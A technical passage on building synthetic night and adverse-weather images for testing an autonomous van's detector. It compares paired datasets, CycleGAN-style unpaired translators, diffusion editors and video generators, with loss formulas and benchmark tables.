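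A moving car has to drive the same route twice to produce matched pairs. For *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a person drove a route once around a closed 69-acre test field in China, and an automated car then followed the recorded path by day and again at night. Software matched frames taken within 5 cm of each other, which gave 13,811 pairs. Four drivers then spent five hours each removing pairs that were visibly misaligned or had people or vehicles in only one of the two photographs. That left 9,538 pairs, so almost a third of the automatic matches were unsuitable even on a closed track.

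Wang and colleagues used their pairs to brighten night images, but the same pairs could train a translator to turn day into night. They include 12 arrangements of street lamps and vehicle lights, which would suit a specification with several severities. The pairs have two serious gaps for the van's test. The other vehicles are parked and the labels cover only cars, so a translator could learn little about how pedestrians look at night. The car carrying the camera also drove at about 9 miles an hour to prevent motion blur. A van at 50 km/h would go more than three times as fast, and its camera would produce blur that appears in almost no training images.

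Photographs taken on public roads match less closely. Porav, Maddern and Newman (2018), in *Adversarial Training for Adverse Conditions*, used drives through Oxford recorded up to a year apart, in conditions including night, rain and snow. They trained first on unmatched images, using cycle consistency to preserve the scene, and then on a small set of well-aligned pairs. Where the camera had turned slightly between drives, they warped one image to fit the other. The second stage compared maps of local features instead of raw pixels, because the aim was to help a robot recognise where it was. The first stage made localisation between day and night more accurate, and the second improved it further.

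The recording set-up can also affect what the translator learns. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A translator trained on the clear and snowy pairs could learn to treat reflections and dirt on the glass as part of snow. They also kept only the stretches with intense bad weather, so these pairs contain few examples of light snow.

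*WeatherProof* (2024) has far more pairs, with 147,800 for training. The clear and bad-weather scenes in each pair differ very little. The pairs cover rain, snow and fog, but not night.

### What moves between the two exposures

Most repeated drives produce only coarse pairs, which show the same stretch of road from slightly different positions and with different traffic. Warping one image onto the other helps, but *FREST* (2024) notes that substantial differences remain because the warping is imperfect and objects move.

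Moving objects are the main danger for a test set. Suppose 1,000 daytime images show a car in the next lane, and in 900 of the matching night photographs the lane is empty. The L1 loss then favours a generator that replaces the car with road. The label in the finished test set still marks a car, so when the detector correctly finds none, the tester blames it for the translator's error. Small camera shifts do less harm. They move the edge of a building a few pixels left in one pair and right in another, and the generator learns to blur it.

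Xia and colleagues dealt with each kind of mismatch separately. They used GPS to match photographs from a 15-kilometre route around Ithaca, New York, with 5,208 training images for each condition. They translated night and snow into sunshine. A tester needs the reverse, but the mismatches are the same in both directions. Their L1 loss excludes every pixel that belongs to a vehicle or person in either photograph and compares each remaining pixel with the best match within three pixels in any direction. For swaying branches and shifting shadows, they added a looser loss, which requires only that a patch of the output resemble the patch at the same place in the target more than it resembles patches from elsewhere.

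| Training | FID, night to sunny | FID, snow to sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN and L1, as in pix2pix | 114.0 | 122.1 |
| Moving objects masked | 106.9 | 119.8 |
| Discriminator no longer sees the source image | 94.8 | 114.8 |
| Patch comparison added | 68.5 | 86.6 |
| Search for the best nearby pixel added | 69.4 | 76.2 |
| CUT, a translator that ignores the pairing | 94.0 | 99.2 |

Until Xia and colleagues changed the losses, pix2pix trained on coarsely matched pairs did worse than CUT, which used the same photographs without pairing them. With all the changes, the translated images had an FID close to 60.1, the score between two real sunny drives.

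Because the mask excludes vehicles and people from the paired losses, the translator learns how those objects change between conditions from the discriminator alone, which checks only whether the result looks plausible. In a test of pedestrian detection, the pixels that matter most would therefore have the weakest supervision. FID doesn't measure this effect separately. The masks also come from an automatic segmenter, so its mistakes affect the translator's training. When Xia and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for masking an object from 0.5 to 0.9, the segmenter missed more objects, and FID for night rose from 69.4 to 85.6.

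### Drawing the photograph from its labels

Another kind of translator starts from a label map, as in the Cityscapes experiment. Each training pair is a photograph and the labels annotators drew on it, so objects are in the same place in both. Pix2pixHD, one such network, works at several scales and compares the discriminator's internal activity on the real and generated images, which gives the generator more detailed feedback than a single estimate. TSIT, from 2020, takes the layout from one input and the style from a second image.

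This method is useful for testing because the labels exist before the picture is generated. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, fed the label maps of 500 Cityscapes images to vid2vid, a related network for video, and ran the same segmenter on the real and generated versions. The segmenter's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians. The label maps can also come from a driving simulator, so a tester can create a scene with a child in the road without endangering anyone. Vid2vid also receives a second map that separates individual objects, because a plain class map merges two overlapping cars into one shape.

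The labels are correct only if the generator draws what they specify. In Isola and colleagues' experiment, the segmenter correctly labelled 66% of the pixels in the generated images and 80% in real photographs, so some of the generated objects were probably unrecognisable.

Starting from the labels also discards the original photograph. The map marks a region as a person but doesn't record that the person wears a dark coat, so the generator has to invent the clothing. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the day photograph but misses the one in the generated night image, the cause could be the darkness or the new coat, and the box-by-box comparison in the van's specification would not separate these causes. A fairer comparison would generate both a day and a night image from the same map, although the pedestrian's clothing may still differ between them.

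The method also needs labelled night images, which are scarce. The generator has to train on night photographs that already have pixel labels before it can draw night streets, and ACDC provides only 400 for training.

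## Training a translator without matched pairs

The van has driven its routes by day and by night for months, so its developer has thousands of photographs in each condition, but hardly any day and night pairs that show the same spot with the same traffic. An unpaired translator needs only these two collections, with no record of which day picture matches which night picture. Since there is no correct night photograph to compare an output with, training needs another way to make each output correspond to its source.

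### Two generators that undo each other

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which trains two generators at once. G turns a day photograph x into night, and F turns a night photograph y into day. The discriminator D_Y distinguishes G's outputs from real night photographs, and D_X distinguishes F's outputs from real day photographs. The adversarial losses have the same form as pix2pix's, except that neither discriminator receives the source image. G's loss therefore uses D_Y(y) and D_Y(G(x)) in place of D(x, y) and D(x, G(x)).

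These losses require only that the outputs, taken together, look like photographs of the target condition. A generator that returned an unrelated night street for each source image could satisfy them. CycleGAN therefore adds a loss for cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an image there and back returns the original:

L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁].

The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and λ L_cyc, with λ = 10. If a day photograph shows a parked lorry but G's night version shows an empty kerb, F receives no information about the lorry. The rebuilt day photograph is then wrong at those pixels, and the cycle loss rises.

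Zhu and colleagues made two changes to stabilise training. They replaced the logarithms in the adversarial losses with squares, so that G minimises (D_Y(G(x)) − 1)² and D_Y minimises (D_Y(y) − 1)² + D_Y(G(x))². If D_Y outputs 0.3 for a generated image, that image adds 0.49 to the generator's loss and 0.09 to the discriminator's. They also kept a buffer of 50 earlier generated images and trained the discriminators on those instead of only the newest ones. Without the buffer, a generator could stop producing a flaw when the discriminator learned to detect it, then produce it again once the discriminator could no longer detect it.

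CycleGAN learned to translate between seasons from 1,273 summer and 854 winter photographs of Yosemite from Flickr, scaled to 256×256 pixels. The paper shows a few of the more successful results but does not score them. Its measurements come from datasets such as Cityscapes, which have matched pairs, although CycleGAN trained without using them. When CycleGAN generated photographs from label maps, a segmenter's output agreed with the maps on 52% of pixels, compared with 71% for pix2pix, which trained on the pairs.

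Zhu and colleagues also tested the model without the cycle loss. Agreement barely changed, at 51%. In the opposite direction, from photographs to label maps, it fell only from 58% to 53%, even though the generator now produced the same label map for every photograph. A single map can score 53% because most Cityscapes images have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Mean IoU shows the difference more clearly. It was 0.16 with the cycle loss, 0.07 without it, and 0.32 for pix2pix.

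Cycle consistency is a particular problem for night images because a real night photograph usually doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the day. An unlit park, for example, may be almost uniformly black. If G made the park that dark, F could not restore the trees, and the cycle loss would penalise G for a faithful image. G can avoid the penalty by leaving the park too bright or by storing the details in pixel differences too faint for a person to notice. Zhu and colleagues found that aerial photographs were almost unchanged after translation into a street map and back, even though they contain far more varied detail than a map, so the generated map must have carried that detail in some form. In the van's test, the cycle loss would tend to keep pedestrians visible when they should have disappeared into the dark.

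### Six matchings for three streets

Even a perfect score on all of these losses does not guarantee the right translation. For example, three streets might each have one day photograph and one night photograph, with the day photographs in one unordered pile and the night photographs in another. G assigns a night photograph to each day photograph, and F reverses the assignment. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do this without using a night photograph twice.

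| Night photograph assigned to streets 1, 2 and 3 | Adversarial loss | Cycle loss | Streets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversarial loss here is the distance between the distributions of generated and real images. It is zero in every row because each night photograph appears exactly a third of the time, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. The cycle loss is also zero because F always returns the original day photograph, even when the night image shows a different street.

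Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved the general result in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*. Let φ be any rearrangement of the day images that leaves each kind of image as common as before. If G and F have zero loss, so does the pair of generators that applies φ before G and undoes φ after F. Any two zero-loss solutions differ by such a rearrangement. With ten equally common images on each side, only one of the 3,628,800 zero-loss translators is correct.

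A translator can also rearrange the content of real photographs. If red and blue cars were equally common, it could turn every red car blue at night and back to red by day. That would not affect a detector's labels, but swapping cyclists and pedestrians would. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The obvious solution was to leave every image unchanged, but the CycleGAN learned to swap 2s and 6s. Zhu and colleagues saw the same kind of error on Cityscapes, where their translator sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings.

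### Why training usually finds the right matching

CycleGAN nevertheless does much better than a randomly chosen matching would. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, attribute this to simplicity. Darkening a street takes a simpler function than replacing it with a different street at night, and a network of limited size may be able to learn only the simpler one. In their toy example, the network has to map the points of one line segment onto a parallel segment. Infinitely many mappings keep the points evenly spread, but a network with two hidden neurons can represent only two of them, one straight across and one mirrored.

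They tested the idea by varying the number of layers in DiscoGAN, a related translator, and using it to turn photographs of men into photographs of women. The table gives the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) and the similarity between each face and its translation, measured by a face-recognition network (higher is better).

| Layers | Distance from real images | Similarity to the source face |
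|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 |

Going from six to eight layers made the images more realistic, but they lost most of their resemblance to the source. A tester who chose the larger network for its realism would therefore get images that preserve less of the original scene. Galanti and colleagues did not test CycleGAN or street scenes, so their best number of layers doesn't carry over to either.

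CycleGAN's design also makes large rearrangements difficult. The generator shrinks a 256×256 image only to a 64×64 grid, so each cell still corresponds to a particular place in the image. Changing a cell's colour is easy, but moving a car to the other side of the road requires coordinated changes in distant cells. Zhu and colleagues found that their translator handled changes of colour and texture well but failed when shapes had to change. For example, it barely changed dogs that it should have turned into cats. This weakness helps a tester who wants every car to stay in its bounding box. The network that exchanged digits had a layer connecting every position to every other, which made the exchange easier to learn.

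An identity loss adds a further constraint. It gives G a real night photograph and penalises any change, and does the same for F with day photographs:

L_identity = E[‖G(y) − y‖₁] + E[‖F(x) − x‖₁].

Zhu and colleagues introduced the identity loss because their translator often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. They gave it a weight of 5, half that of the cycle loss, and reported using it for paintings and flowers but not for seasons. The identity loss doesn't rule out the five wrong matchings in the toy case, since a flexible enough network could return night photographs unchanged and still pair the day photographs with the wrong night ones. But the same network has to process both kinds of image, which favours leaving shapes where they are.

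Moriakov and colleagues analysed a different version, which penalises the difference between each photograph and its own translation. For day and night, this would penalise the darkening, so the penalty's weight would have to be small, and many wrong solutions would then have only a slightly higher loss than the right one. On brain scans, a higher weight increased the loss for mirrored outputs but did not always bring the translations closer to the true scans.

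The starting weights can also affect which solution training reaches. Zhu and colleagues drew theirs at random from a narrow normal distribution and did not compare alternatives. A tester can train the translator twice from different random weights and compare the two night versions of each street. If a cyclist appears in one and a pedestrian in the other, the losses were not enough to determine what belonged there.

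### One code for both conditions

*Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017) adds the assumption that a day photograph and a night photograph of the same scene share a single latent code, a compact set of numbers that might represent "car in front, trees in back". The paper's translator, UNIT, has an encoder for each condition that computes the code from a photograph, and a generator for each condition that turns a code into an image. To translate a day photograph into night, UNIT passes it through the day encoder and then the night generator.

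Each encoder and the generator for the same condition form a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code, adds random noise to the code and rebuilds the image. UNIT trains with four kinds of loss:

- The reconstruction loss, with weight 100, compares each photograph with the version rebuilt in its own condition.
- The code loss, with weight 0.1, keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard normal distribution.
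- The adversarial loss, with weight 10, compares translated images with real photographs of the target condition.
- The cycle loss translates an image there and back and applies the reconstruction and code losses again, with the same weights.

These losses don't force a day photograph and its true night counterpart to share a code. In the toy case, the night encoder could give street 2 the code that the day encoder gives street 1. Liu and colleagues make this less likely by having the two encoders share the weights of their last layers and the two generators share the weights of their first layers. The networks then have to process the more abstract features of both conditions in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared weights alone don't guarantee matching codes.

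When UNIT translated satellite photographs into street maps, it got 60.0% of pixels right, averaged over five training runs. Removing weight sharing, which left essentially a CycleGAN, lowered this to 56.9%. Removing only the cycle loss lowered it to 56.8%, so the two constraints helped about equally.

For street scenes, Liu and colleagues took frames from driving videos recorded on different days and in different cities: 86,165 sunny daytime images, 36,280 at night, 28,915 in rain, 6,838 in summer and 6,044 in snow. They translated the images at 640×480 pixels and showed examples without scoring them. Day to night, the direction testers need, was easier than night to day, which required the translator to add detail. UNIT's main limitation is that it produces essentially one night image per street.

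### Many nights for one street

*Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) removed this limitation by splitting the code in two. In its translator, MUNIT, the content code describes the layout of the scene and is common to both conditions. The style code describes how the scene looks, and each condition has its own set of styles. To make a night image, MUNIT takes the content code c₁ of the day photograph, draws a random night style s₂ from a normal distribution, and passes both to the night generator G₂. Drawing a different s₂ produces a different night image of the same scene.

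Besides the adversarial loss, training penalises three reconstruction errors. Writing E₁ and E₂ for the day and night encoders, with a superscript c for content and s for style, they are

‖G₁(E₁ᶜ(x₁), E₁ˢ(x₁)) − x₁‖₁,

‖E₂ᶜ(G₂(c₁, s₂)) − c₁‖₁,

‖E₂ˢ(G₂(c₁, s₂)) − s₂‖₁.

The first loss requires the codes of a day photograph to contain enough information to rebuild it. The second requires the night image to keep the content of the day photograph, and the third, like the reverse task in BicycleGAN, requires the night image's style to be recoverable. Losses for the night photographs mirror these. Huang and colleagues did not require ordinary cycle consistency, because they proved that it would reduce the translator to one output per input. Their losses imply a weaker condition, in which a night image returns to the original day photograph if the generator also receives the original day style.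 The night image therefore doesn't have to record the colour of the daytime sky, but it does have to record the layout, so the losses still penalise hiding a pedestrian completely.

Huang and colleagues measured variety by turning outline drawings into photographs of shoes and computing how much the outputs for the same drawing differed. The difference was 0.109 for MUNIT, 0.011 for UNIT and 0.010 for CycleGAN. BicycleGAN, which needs matched pairs, reached 0.104. Without the style reconstruction loss, MUNIT's figure fell to 0.070 and many of its outputs were almost identical. Huang and colleagues also show winter versions of one summer street scene with different amounts of snow, but they did not measure the variety in street scenes.

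MUNIT can also take the style from a photograph instead of drawing it at random, so the van's tester could extract one style from a real photograph of each severity. However, the style encoder averages over the whole photograph, and the resulting code adjusts the strength of each feature everywhere in the image. The code could brighten all the street lamps but would have difficulty lighting one and leaving the next dark. Random styles therefore vary the overall look of the night more than which lights are on.

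*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also uses MUNIT. The style code represents natural variation, and the content code represents the features that determine the label. Training doesn't guarantee that the two separate cleanly. For example, if most of the night photographs show empty roads, the style code for night may come to include empty roads.

### Several conditions in one translator

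CycleGAN needs two generators for every pair of conditions, so five conditions, which form ten pairs, would take 20 generators. StarGAN, from 2018, uses one generator that receives the desired condition as an extra input. Huang and colleagues point out that such translators still give only one output for each source image and target condition. A tester could define "night with lamps" and "night with headlights only" as separate conditions, but would have to sort the training photographs that way.

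Weather GAN, from Li, Kou and Zhao (2021), in *Weather GAN*, handles sunny, cloudy, foggy, rainy and snowy images, but not night. It first translates the whole picture and then decides which parts of the translation to keep. One module marks signs of weather such as blue sky, cloud and wet ground, and another estimates which regions need to change. Multiplying their outputs gives a map T(x) with values from 0 to 1. If G₀(x) is the first translation, the final image is

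G(x) = αT(x) · G₀(x) + (1 − αT(x)) · x.

Where T(x) is 0, the translated image keeps the pixels of the source photograph, so labelled objects outside the marked areas don't change. This can also make an image inconsistent, for example by leaving a pedestrian in bright sunlight under a snowy sky. When day is translated into night, almost every pixel should change, so the map would protect very little.

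The number α lets the tester set the strength of the weather, which most translators don't allow. But it works by blending, so at α = 0.5, every pixel in a patch of ground that should be fully covered in snow becomes half snow and half bare asphalt, whereas real light snow covers only some places.

Li and colleagues trained on more than 20,000 photographs and checked the results with a separate weather classifier. For translation between sunny and snowy, the classifier recognised the intended weather in 75% of Weather GAN's images, 67% of CycleGAN's, 55% of MUNIT's and 50% of UNIT's. The hardest pair was snow and rain, at 44% for Weather GAN. Weather GAN had the lowest (best) FID for all ten pairs of conditions, but CycleGAN did better for sunny and snowy on a related distance measure. MUNIT produces varied outputs, but they were often the least realistic of the four models' by FID.

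### Matching patches without a return trip

*Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) introduced CUT, which dispenses with the second generator and the cycle loss. It compares small regions of the output directly with the source image. The feature vector v of an output patch should be closer to v⁺, the vector of the source patch in the same place, than to the vectors v₁⁻, …, v_N⁻ of source patches elsewhere. The loss for one patch is

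−log [exp(v·v⁺/τ) / (exp(v·v⁺/τ) + Σₙ exp(v·vₙ⁻/τ))],

where τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss separates similar patches. CUT samples 256 locations in each of five layers, whose features cover areas from a single pixel to 99×99 pixels.

In the toy case, this loss can distinguish the right matching from the others, because the kerbs and windows of street 2 don't line up with those of street 1. But it doesn't ensure that a patch keeps its meaning. If the translator turned all sky into trees, each patch of trees might still match its own patch of sky better than it matched the rest of the picture. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) reports that CUT does swap content in this way when the two sets of photographs differ in content. Complete darkness also raises the loss, since black patches all look alike and the network can't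 match them to their places in the source.

CUT's method is still in use. *Promise and challenges of heart chamber segmentation from non-contrast CT scans* (2026) uses it, with a modified patch loss, to turn one type of heart scan into another.

### A recipe for one driving camera

Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021), of Volkswagen's innovation centre in California, adapted CycleGAN to a camera with a resolution of 1920×1208 in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*. They started with a translator that other researchers had trained on day and night photographs from BDD100K and Mapillary, a worldwide collection of street images. They then trained it further on 1,800 unlabelled pairs of day and night images from their own camera. CycleGAN doesn't use the pairing, so a developer using this method needs only 1,800 day images and 1,800 night images.

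The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was one millionth, or 1/200 of the rate Zhu and colleagues used to train from scratch. Small steps keep the translator close to what it learned from the larger collections, so the pretrained weights also give it a good starting point among the many possible matchings.

Training used random 360×360 crops instead of shrunken pictures, which kept the details sharp. The trained generator then translated whole images at full resolution, which is possible because it applies the same small filters at every position in an image of any size. But each crop covers less than 6% of the picture, so it rarely shows both a street lamp and the distant pavement it lights. The standard CycleGAN generator also rescales its features using their average over the whole input, and that average differs between a crop of dark road and a full street. A developer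 should therefore check the brightness of full-size outputs, even if the crops looked right.

Xu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and chose the best saved version by looking at its images once.

They also tried to make the translator take more care with vehicles. On the path from day to night and back, they multiplied the cycle loss by a weight at each pixel:

L = Σₙ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖Xᵢⱼ − F(G(X))ᵢⱼ‖₁,

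where n runs over the images and i and j over the pixels. The weight w is 10 for cars, motorbikes and large vehicles and 1 for everything else. The training images had no labels, so a detector trained on daytime photographs located the vehicles. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high in a 360×360 crop. It covers 7.7% of the pixels, but with the weights it accounts for about 46% of the loss if the errors are equally large everywhere.

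To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues trained a detector on real day images and translated night images, then tested it on real night photographs. Its mAP was 0.445 with the ordinary CycleGAN and 0.455 with the weighted loss. They gave no spread for these two scores, but repeated training runs in their other experiments had standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.04 for overall mAP, so the difference of 0.01 may be due to chance.

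The weighted loss can still be low when the car is barely visible in the night image, because it only compares the rebuilt day image with the original. A faint trace of the car is enough if F can restore the car from it. The van's developer would also have to add pedestrians to the weighted classes, and any pedestrian the daytime detector missed would still count as background.

### Choosing the photographs and when to stop

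An unpaired translator can learn any difference between its two sets of photographs, including differences unrelated to night. Suppose pedestrians appear in 30% of the day crops and 10% of the night crops. A perfect translator would keep them all, so 30% of its night images would contain pedestrians. If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated night images, a crop with a pedestrian has only a 10/(10 + 30) = 25% chance of being real, while a crop without one has a 90/(90 + 70) = 56% chance. The discriminator therefore penalises pedestrians however realistic they look, and the generator can lower its loss by erasing some of them.

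The cycle loss discourages this, but the translator may satisfy it by hiding a trace of the original image in its output, as with the map and the aerial photograph. It is safer to balance the two sets before training. The developer can take both from the same routes and months, count people and vehicles by hand in a few hundred images from each, and remove images from the fuller set until the shares are similar. Hand counts are needed because a detector misses more people at night, which would make balanced sets appear unbalanced. Rare content needs the same attention. Zhu and colleagues' translator, which turned horses into zebras, failed on a photograph of a man riding a horse because its training images included no riders.

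Both sets should also come from the same camera, in the same position behind the same windscreen. Otherwise, the translator may learn another camera's colour balance as part of night, and the detector's score would reflect both the darkness and the change of camera. A large public collection is still useful for the first stage of training, as in Xu and colleagues' method, provided the last stage uses the van's own images.

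Resolution determines which objects the translator can preserve. A pedestrian 60 pixels tall in a 1920-pixel-wide image is only 8 pixels tall when the image shrinks to a width of 256. Crops keep the pedestrian at full size but show less of the surrounding street. A developer should therefore use the largest crops that fit in memory.

The losses are a poor guide to when to stop training. Each network's loss depends on how good the other has become, so a falling generator loss may only mean that the discriminator has got worse. The developer can reasonably choose a version of the translator by eye, but should judge it on photographs left out of training, because Zhu and colleagues found that translations of training images often looked better than translations of new ones. A missing pedestrian is easier to notice when each translation is placed beside its source image. The developer should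 not use the detector under test to make the choice, because keeping the version on which it scored best would make the test underestimate the effect of darkness.

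## Choosing between GANs, diffusion models and simulators

A CycleGAN for the delivery van needs night photographs from the van's own camera. Some newer translators don't need them, because they start from a network that has learned what night looks like from a huge collection of captioned pictures. Others calculate the change from the physics of light and rain.

### How a diffusion model edits an image

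A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. Training mixes an image z₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε,

where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives z_t and t and learns to output ε − z₀, the direction from the image towards the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Suppose one value is 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2 and the right output is −1.2, so going back the remaining half gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8. Real estimates are rougher than this, especially near pure noise, which is why the program needs many steps. Baresi and colleagues used 30 and found that more steps did not give significantly better images.

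*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a translator for driving videos, uses this formula. Stable Diffusion, an earlier and widely used model, mixes image and noise in different proportions and predicts the noise itself. Like *RealWeather*, it works backwards from noise in steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a diffusion model can produce many night versions of the same street.

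Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image, which is a problem for small objects. Its encoder shrinks the picture eightfold in each direction and keeps four numbers per cell, so a 512×512 colour photograph goes from 786,432 values to 16,384. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide becomes two cells wide. In *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models*, Parmar, Park and colleagues (2024) found that translating images into night through such an encoder lost text, street signs and distant cars unless the researchers added connections that bypassed it.

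### Text instructions, masks and edges

Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of controlling a diffusion model on images from a driving simulator. The simplest is a written instruction. InstructPix2Pix takes the source image x and an instruction c, such as "change season to autumn", and makes three estimates at each step: one without either input, one with the image alone and one with both. It combines them as

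e = e(∅, ∅) + s_I [e(x, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T [e(x, c) − e(x, ∅)].

Raising the image guidance s_I strengthens the influence of the photograph, but too much leaves the picture almost unedited. Raising the text guidance s_T strengthens the influence of the instruction, but too much distorts the road. Baresi and colleagues settled on s_I = 2 and s_T = 10. Both settings apply to the whole picture, so a tester can't use them to darken the sky while keeping a pedestrian in place. They also don't measure severity, since a text guidance of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular level of darkness.

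Inpainting leaves part of the image unchanged. The tester supplies a mask of the road, and Stable Diffusion repaints everything outside it to match a text description. The simulator provides a perfect mask, whereas a photograph would need a segmenter, whose mistakes would carry over into the image. Because the road's pixels don't change, the road keeps its exact shape but also its daytime light. Under a black sky it would still be sunlit, without headlight beams or the shine of wet asphalt. In a second simulator, which had city traffic, Baresi and colleagues also kept pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights unchanged. That makes sense for testing whether new surroundings distract a driving network, but a detector would be tested on daylit pedestrians against a dark background.

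The third method repairs this mismatch with a second pass. It adds noise to the inpainted picture and then denoises the whole image, road included, using ControlNet, an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion follow an extra input, in this case a map of the edges in the original image. More noise helps the road blend in with its surroundings but can also change its shape. Baresi and colleagues chose a noise level of 50%. Giving the edges more weight keeps the road in place but makes the pictures less varied and realistic.

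Edge maps are an awkward guide for generating night images because, like pix2pix's skip connections, they carry over daytime outlines that should disappear in the dark. ControlNet can follow a label map instead, which leaves out shadows cast by the sun but also leaves out the details of a pedestrian's clothes.

An automatic check of the road's shape rejected about 48% of the images made by instruction, 12% of those made by inpainting with the second pass, and under 1% of those made by inpainting alone. Rejected images had to be generated again, so the instruction method had the longest test runs even though it took the least time per image.

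### One diffusion step, trained like a GAN

Parmar and colleagues built CycleGAN-Turbo from SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion. In a one-step model, the starting noise fixes the picture's layout. Adding the source image through a ControlNet branch therefore gives the network two conflicting layouts. CycleGAN-Turbo avoids this by feeding in the source image in place of the noise.

Most of the pretrained weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small set of added ones. The same network translates in both directions, and the caption "Driving in the night" or "Driving in the day" sets the target condition. Training uses CycleGAN's adversarial, cycle and identity losses, so the tester still needs unpaired photographs of both conditions.

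Parmar and colleagues compared day-to-night translators on BDD100K images at 512×512 pixels. Structure distance measures how much the layout changed, using features from DINO, a vision network. Lower is better in every column.

| Translator | FID | Structure distance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 36.3 | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| CUT | 40.7 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 80.7 | 2.1 | 11.41 |
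| CycleGAN-Turbo | 31.3 | 3.0 | 0.29 |

InstructPix2Pix preserved the layout best but matched real night photographs worst by far, which suggests it changed the images too little. CycleGAN-Turbo did slightly better than CycleGAN on both measures, and people choosing the more convincing night picture preferred it only 54% of the time.

When Parmar and colleagues trained CycleGAN-Turbo to turn horses into zebras, starting from random instead of pretrained weights raised FID from 40.1 to 128.6. Adding connections from the encoder to the decoder, and training all three together, cut structure distance from 4.4 to 2.1 and barely changed FID. The model's main drawback for testing is that it has no guidance setting that a tester could adjust to get a darker night.

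*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (May 2026) still used CycleGAN-Turbo as a baseline. Night remains harder than other conditions for one-step translators. *MariData* (2026) trained three of them on scenes at sea. Fog and sunset worked well, but translating between day and night often produced severe visual anomalies, which the paper links to bias in the training data.

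### General image editors

The general image editors of 2025 and 2026, such as FLUX.2-dev, Google's Nano Banana and Qwen's image editor, need no training set. They take a photograph and a long written instruction. Ning and colleagues published the prompts they used with FLUX.2-dev to remove bad weather. For snow, they list roads, pavements, vehicles, roofs, people and plants separately and require the road layout, vehicle shapes and pedestrian positions to stay identical. For fog, they forbid new buildings in places the fog had hidden. A tester turning day into night would need an equally explicit list.

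However, a prompt does not constrain the editor in the way a mask does. In *HorizonComposer*, Soroco, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana and Qwen to edit single frames of driving videos. They warn that such editors can misplace vehicles and invent objects, and one of their examples gained a yellow traffic light that was not in the source. For the van, a general editor is a quick way to try out a condition before anyone collects photographs of it. The tester should save the images with the prompt and model version, since a hosted editor's provider may replace the model.

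### Keeping a video steady

An editor that processes each frame separately can light a shop window in one frame and darken it in the next. This flicker is a serious fault when the model under test compares successive frames, as the steering network Rambo does. Video translators reduce flicker by generating many frames together.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAWG*, combine three drawings of each frame. A depth map shows only the rough layout, so the weather can change freely. Line art records details down to the bark of trees, which protects objects but resists the new weather. A sketch falls between the two. AutoAWG uses each one where it suits:

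C = [C_depth, C_line × M_object, C_sketch × (1 − M_sky)].

Each mask M equals 1 inside the named region and 0 elsewhere, so the line art guides only the vehicles, people, signs and traffic lights; the sketch guides everything except the sky; and the depth map guides the whole frame. The training loss counts errors on the masked objects twice.

| Guidance | Frames classified as the target weather | Detection mAP |
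|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 100% | 0.525 |
| Line art only | 56% | 0.652 |
| All three everywhere | 54% | 0.667 |
| All three, divided by region | 96% | 0.639 |
| Divided by region, with the extra loss | 95% | 0.659 |

Dividing the guidance by region made the weather far more recognisable and reduced detection accuracy very little. Counting object errors three times instead of twice lowered the weather figure to 91% without improving detection.

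ACDC contains only still images of fog, rain, snow and night. AutoAWG turns each one into a 45-frame video by cropping steadily closer to the vanishing point, as if the car were driving forward. Nothing in these clips moves independently, so the model has to learn how traffic moves from nuScenes, a collection of real driving videos. For long videos, it generates one segment at a time and starts each from the last frame of the one before. In one example, a white van stayed recognisable for 250 frames.

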